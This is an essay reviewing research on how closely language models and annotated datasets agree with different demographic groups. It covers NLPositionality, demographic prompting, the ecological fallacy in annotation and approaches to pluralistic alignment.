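In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) could not establish whether GPT-4 matched some demographic groups better than others, and concluded that the comparison would require more data. They used part of DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average annotator rating at 0.59, above the median annotator's 0.51.

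This is informative because DICES has far more ratings per item than most datasets. Most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In the part that Movva and colleagues studied, 112 people each rated all 350 conversations, so the averages were much less noisy. But those people came from ten groups defined by race and gender, with about 11 people per group. A few unusual members can shift the average of a group that small, and NLPositionality's smallest groups are even smaller.

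### Giving every group the same number of ratings

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested the effect of group size directly. They compared 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the ratings of 971 annotators on offensiveness, politeness and the intimacy of tweets. The models had 4 billion to 70 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. Eleven were base models, trained to continue text, and twelve were instruction-tuned versions, trained further to follow requests.

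Rather than take a single answer from each model, the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each of the five possible ratings. They compared these probabilities with the spread of ratings in each human group. In one of their examples, four men rated a comment 2, 2, 3 and 3, while four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, so a method that uses averages would miss the difference. Their similarity score is:

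$$
s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}|P_k - Q_k|
$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that the model gives to ratings of $k$ or lower, and $Q_k$ is the share of the group's ratings at $k$ or lower. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they are entirely at opposite ends of the scale. The men's and women's ratings in the example have a similarity of 0.75.

When the prompt contained no demographic information, the models agreed best overall with White and college-educated annotators. The average gap between the scores for White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. The scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01. Base models generally agreed best with the oldest annotators, while most instruction-tuned models agreed best with the youngest.

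The pattern was weaker on offensiveness, the task most like hate speech detection. Nine of the twelve instruction-tuned models were closer to White than to Black annotators, compared with all twelve on the other two tasks. Nine were also closest to people with a high-school education or less, contrary to the overall pattern of closer agreement with college graduates.

The researchers then kept one randomly chosen annotation per group for each text, repeated the draw 20 times and averaged the results. This removes the advantage of a larger group. Most of the base models' gaps shrank substantially, and a few reversed. Base models spread their probability widely over the five ratings, so they resemble a large group's spread of answers more than a single rating. The instruction-tuned models' gaps also shrank, but all of these models still agreed more with White annotators, while the education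 gap reversed in two. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore rely on the order of the groups rather than the size of the gaps.

This is the best available answer to the objection about noise, and it supports a racial difference in instruction-tuned models. It does not test the largest difference in NLPositionality, which is between English-speaking countries and the rest of the world. POPQUORN and the part of DICES that Movva and colleagues used contain only US annotators, and Alipour and colleagues compared only genders and ethnic groups. Drawing equal numbers of ratings from each cultural sphere would help test that difference, but NLPositionality has too few ratings from most spheres for a precise result.

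### Demographics as a proxy for perspective

Even if the gaps between groups are real, they may not measure perspective well, which is what positionality is supposed to mean. Aroyo and colleagues use demographics as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that their list of demographics leaves out sexual orientation, socioeconomic status and disability. They also analyse one trait at a time, so they cannot tell whether, for example, older Black women differ from what one would expect from the separate scores for age, ethnicity and gender. Their volunteers all had internet access and chose to take a test about AI, so they may differ from other people from the same countries.

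The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, examined how much knowing a person's demographic group helps predict their labels. They trained models to predict how each of 5,002 US annotators would label comments for toxicity. The basic model had a separate output layer for each annotator. A second version added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and a control version assigned people to those groups at random.

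Using real groups did not significantly improve on the basic model or on random groups. For women, macro F1, an accuracy measure out of 100, was 62.23 for the basic model, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random ones. But the basic model was already trained on each person's own labels, which may contain whatever information a demographic category could add. Orlikowski and colleagues say their result does not show that demographics are useless, since they can still help when nothing else is known about a person.

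*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with large language models. Training the models on annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of individual ratings, but training on each annotator's own ratings helped considerably.

Neither result contradicts NLPositionality, because its scores describe group averages. A dataset can match White volunteers' average more closely than Black volunteers' average and still suit many Black users better than many White ones. A sample of a person's own labels is a better guide to whether the dataset suits them than their demographic group is.

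## What the method contributes to pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of building AI systems that serve people with differing values and perspectives. An alignment score can show developers that a system agrees with some people's judgments more closely than others', but how they should respond depends on whom the system serves and what it is used to decide.

### Recommendations for dataset builders

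Santy and colleagues recommend that researchers record their design choices, publish the demographics of their annotators, and state their own positionality and assumptions. To keep peer review anonymous, researchers can add the positionality statement after acceptance. In their own statement, Santy and colleagues write that they all live in the United States and know the harms of design bias mostly from research rather than personal experience.

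Documentation helps other people decide whether a dataset suits them, but it doesn't change the labels. NLPositionality also recommends recruiting annotators from more varied backgrounds and involving communities harmed by design biases, for example through panels of people with first-hand experience. It favours perspectivism, the view that disagreement among annotators carries information, and recommends that researchers publish every annotator's label rather than one merged label. The paper's own alignment score averages the ratings within each group, so it discards some of the disagreement that publishing every label would preserve.

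NLPositionality accepts that some systems need not work for everyone, and it praises specialised projects such as MasakhaNER, a dataset for recognising names in African languages, and AfroLM, a language model for African languages. Poor agreement with Americans' judgments would hardly be a fault in such a project. A gap in scores is more worrying in a system offered to everyone.

### When two groups split

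Suppose someone comments "Typical islanders, always late" under a news story about a ferry. Eight of ten islanders call the comment hateful, but only two of ten mainlanders do. If a dataset labels it hateful, the label agrees with 80% of the islanders and 20% of the mainlanders. The opposite label reverses those figures, so changing the label raises agreement with one group by as much as it lowers agreement with the other.

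Averaging the labels hides the disagreement between the two groups. If "hateful" counts as 1 and "not hateful" as −1, the islanders average 0.6 and the mainlanders −0.6. The overall average is 0, which means "not sure", an answer that nobody gave. Adding annotators would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes three ways for a model to handle such disagreement: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

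An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers, meaning those with some evidence behind them or support from a significant part of the population. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. Such a model would explain why most islanders find the comment hateful and most mainlanders don't. An alignment score cannot test whether a model presents all the reasonable answers, because the score needs a single number for each item. The ratings behind the score are more useful, since they can reveal an answer that is common in one group but rare overall. Developers still have to decide which answers are reasonable, and accepting too many creates false balance. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give several perspectives, whereas an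 earlier system combined a general model with several community-specific ones.

A steerably pluralistic model adopts a particular perspective on request. Researchers could partly test this with an alignment score by asking the model to judge as an islander and checking whether its correlation with islanders' ratings rises. The correlation could still be high if the model ranked the comments correctly but judged all of them too harshly. Sorensen and colleagues list NLPositionality among earlier measurements of steerable pluralism, although it tested models only in their default state.

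A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If the population were half islanders and half mainlanders, the model would call the comment hateful half the time. If 90% were mainlanders, it would do so 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). An alignment score cannot test for this either, because a group that splits evenly has the same average as a group whose members are all unsure. Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions instead. NLPositionality's individual ratings would allow that comparison in principle, but most of its groups have too few ratings per item.

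Someone also has to choose the population. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists global users, local communities, experts and historically marginalised groups as candidates. It also warns that inequality shapes the distribution of opinions, so a model that copies that distribution may repeat existing exclusions.

### Comparison with opinion surveys

Researchers can also use opinion polls to find out whose views a model reflects. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's US polls. They compared the probability a model assigned to each answer with the share of respondents who chose it, both overall and in 60 demographic groups. Occhipinti and colleagues later adopted this study's similarity score.

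OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 for how closely it matched very conservative respondents and 0.768 for very liberal ones. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was also tuned with human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.711, so it matched both groups less closely, and liberals more closely than conservatives. It also gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Sorensen and colleagues cite results like these as evidence that standard alignment training may reduce distributional pluralism.

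*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the survey approach beyond the United States. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), researchers now widely use its questions and those of Santurkar and colleagues as benchmarks for distributional alignment. Santurkar and colleagues had described their set as a probe for finding problems, and warned developers against simply maximising the score.

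NLPositionality directly measures whether people find a particular comment hateful. A person's opinion on gun policy, which a poll might record, is weak evidence of that. The method can also test a dataset's labels before anyone trains a model on them. Polls have far better samples, however. Pew typically has thousands of respondents per poll and weights their answers to correct for sampling bias, whereas some of NLPositionality's groups consist of a few volunteers.

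### Asking a model to judge as a member of a group

A developer who finds a gap might try demographic prompting, telling the model to answer as a member of a stated group. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this on the same open-weight models and rating tasks they had used to study default agreement. They measured whether the instruction brought a model's distribution of ratings closer to that of the real group.

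The demographic prompt helped 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, left two unchanged and made five worse. Its average effect on the instruction-tuned models was near zero, but the effect differed between groups. The prompt brought these models slightly closer to White annotators and to men, but moved them away from Black annotators by 0.033 on the similarity scale. Without any demographic prompt, the gap between White and Black annotators was 0.047.

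The models' similarity to annotators fell most on offensiveness, where it dropped by 0.074 for Black annotators, by 0.035 for Asian annotators and for women, and by 0.087 when the prompt specified a Black woman. Larger models matched annotators better by default but did not respond better to the prompts.

The models seem to have followed stereotypes about how the groups rate. The table compares some groups' real differences from the average annotator with the changes the prompts caused in instruction-tuned models' ratings. Ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1.

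| Task | Group | Real difference | Change from prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Politeness | White | −0.001 | +0.051 |

The demographic prompt exaggerated a real difference by about half for Black annotators, created a difference for women where almost none exists, and moved the politeness ratings in the wrong direction for Asian annotators. Prompting still improved agreement on politeness in general, because the models had been rating the emails as less polite than people did, and almost any demographic prompt raised their ratings.

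Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make a more favourable case for models in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of that group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because a few people are a poor guide to a large group. If a share $p$ of the group finds a comment toxic, the average of $k$ randomly chosen members' yes-or-no answers has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/k$. A model's estimate is better when

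$$
b^2 + v < \frac{p(1-p)}{k}
$$

where $b$ is the model's systematic error and $v$ is the variance of its estimates. Suppose 80% of islanders find a comment hateful. Asking four of them gives an expected squared error of 0.16 / 4 = 0.04. A model that always answers 60% has the same squared error, despite being wrong by 20 percentage points. Asking more islanders reduces the human error, but asking the same model again does not remove its bias.

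Amin and colleagues therefore recommend using models to estimate the judgments of broad groups when there is little money for annotation, or when the only available annotators come from outside the group. They expect people to do better for small, specific and cohesive groups. On the DICES chatbot conversations, the model they tested had higher error as they defined groups more narrowly, and its error was generally higher for less common racial groups. People were also better than most models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's judgments of each comment would differ. Amin and colleagues add that some decisions need the participation of the people affected, even if a model's estimate is more accurate.

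The two sets of results are compatible. Amin and colleagues asked for a percentage and compared models with small samples of people, while Occhipinti and colleagues asked models to play a role and compared the results with the same models' default answers. A model can estimate a group's average reasonably well and still misjudge how that group differs from others. Pluralistic alignment depends on those differences, so demographic prompting is a poor substitute for asking the group.

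### Directing human effort to the groups that models misjudge

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) combines model ratings with a limited number of human ones. The method first collects human ratings at random and uses them to train a predictor of the model's error from annotators' demographics. It then collects more ratings from the groups where the predicted error is larger. Finally, it uses the human ratings to correct the model's estimate of each group's average, weighting them to compensate for the uneven sampling.

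With GPT-5.2, people aged 50 and over were the hardest age group to estimate. On offensiveness, the model alone misestimated their average rating by more than 24 percentage points. Correcting it with randomly sampled human ratings reduced the error to 5.64 points, and the targeted method reduced it to 5.24, so most of the improvement came from using human ratings at all. But the targeted method's average error across the three age groups was 6.04 points, against 3.86 with random sampling, which implies that the average error for the two younger groups rose from about 3.0 to 6.4 points.

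A developer also needs to know when a model is good enough to replace human annotators. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test for this. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. The model passes if the replacement reduces agreement among the labels by no more than a small margin, by default 10% of the human disagreement.

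Omar and colleagues applied the test to 11 models on the DICES conversations. Four models passed when the human labels came from the whole pool of annotators: Google's Gemma-3-12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. They then repeated the test separately within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two other groups.

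These failures were narrow, and a model tested 13 times is more likely to fail at least once by chance. The Latinx group had only 22 annotators, and they agreed with one another more than the members of any other group did, which made it harder for a model to preserve their agreement. The results are therefore weak evidence that these three models serve Latinx people badly, but they show that a pooled test can miss a possible problem in a smaller group.

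### A defect or a position

Murray-Rust and colleagues object to the word "bias" but accept it for systems that make decisions, because a law, a protected attribute or a benchmark can supply an outside standard. They argue that there is no such standard for the general use of a language model. When a model helps someone write a story or think through a moral question, there is no decision to audit and no neutral answer to compare with. They would rather ask what position the model's output expresses and who is answerable for it.

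On their account, this position builds up in layers, from the training texts and the people who rate the model's answers to the developer's instructions and the conversation itself. An alignment score measures the result without showing which layer produced it. They also consider the objection that they are applying a concept developed by and for marginalised people to corporate products. They answer that they aim to challenge people's excessive trust in models whose makers present them as neutral.

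Within NLPositionality, their argument fits GPT-4's moral judgments fairly well, since people have no agreed standard for whether a controversial action is acceptable. It fits hate-speech detection less well, because a platform that uses a detector to remove comments makes decisions that others can audit.

If a filter misses more insults aimed at Indian journalists than at American ones, the Indian journalists get less protection. Telling them that the filter has an American position does not help unless they can challenge the filter or choose another. But showing that they get less protection requires evidence such as how much abuse the filter misses for each group, and a lower correlation between the filter's labels and Indian annotators' judgments is not enough.

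Murray-Rust and colleagues would preserve disagreement instead of averaging it away, and Santy and colleagues recommend the same for labels. They differ mainly on what would count as success. "Bias" suggests a fault that developers could in principle remove, while "position" implies that every system will have one, which its makers should defend.

### Equal agreement as a goal

Someone can consider unequal agreement a defect without wanting equal agreement with every group. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a model cannot match Democrats and Republicans on abortion at the same time, and that closer agreement with people who hold racist views is undesirable.

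Equal scores can also all be low. Perspective's agreement scores with White, Asian and Black volunteers differ by at most 0.06, while Rewire's differ by up to 0.20, but all three groups agree more with Rewire. A minimum level of agreement for every group would be a better goal than equality, and the group-wise version of Omar and colleagues' test comes close to this.

Giving every group's judgment equal weight is hardest to defend when the speech is about one of those groups. Islanders may recognise "always late" as an old insult that employers use to turn them away, while mainlanders see only a joke about ferries. Islanders also bear the consequences if the comment stays up. Both are reasons to give their judgment more weight, and the recommendation to involve harmed communities also supports this. A distributionally pluralistic model would give their judgment less weight than mainlanders'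 wherever islanders are a minority.

But deferring to the targeted group also has problems. Following the majority of islanders means overruling the two out of ten who did not find the comment hateful. Members of a group may also call fair criticism hateful, for instance when it concerns their leaders. And some texts have several targets, such as the "Zionist plot" text, which attacks both women and Jews.

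NLPositionality could inform this choice if it reported separate scores for texts about each group, comparing the judgments of that group's members with everyone else's. Dynahate records the targets of its hateful texts, so the analysis is possible in principle. The main obstacle is that groups such as Jewish volunteers gave few ratings, and only some of those were for texts about their own group.
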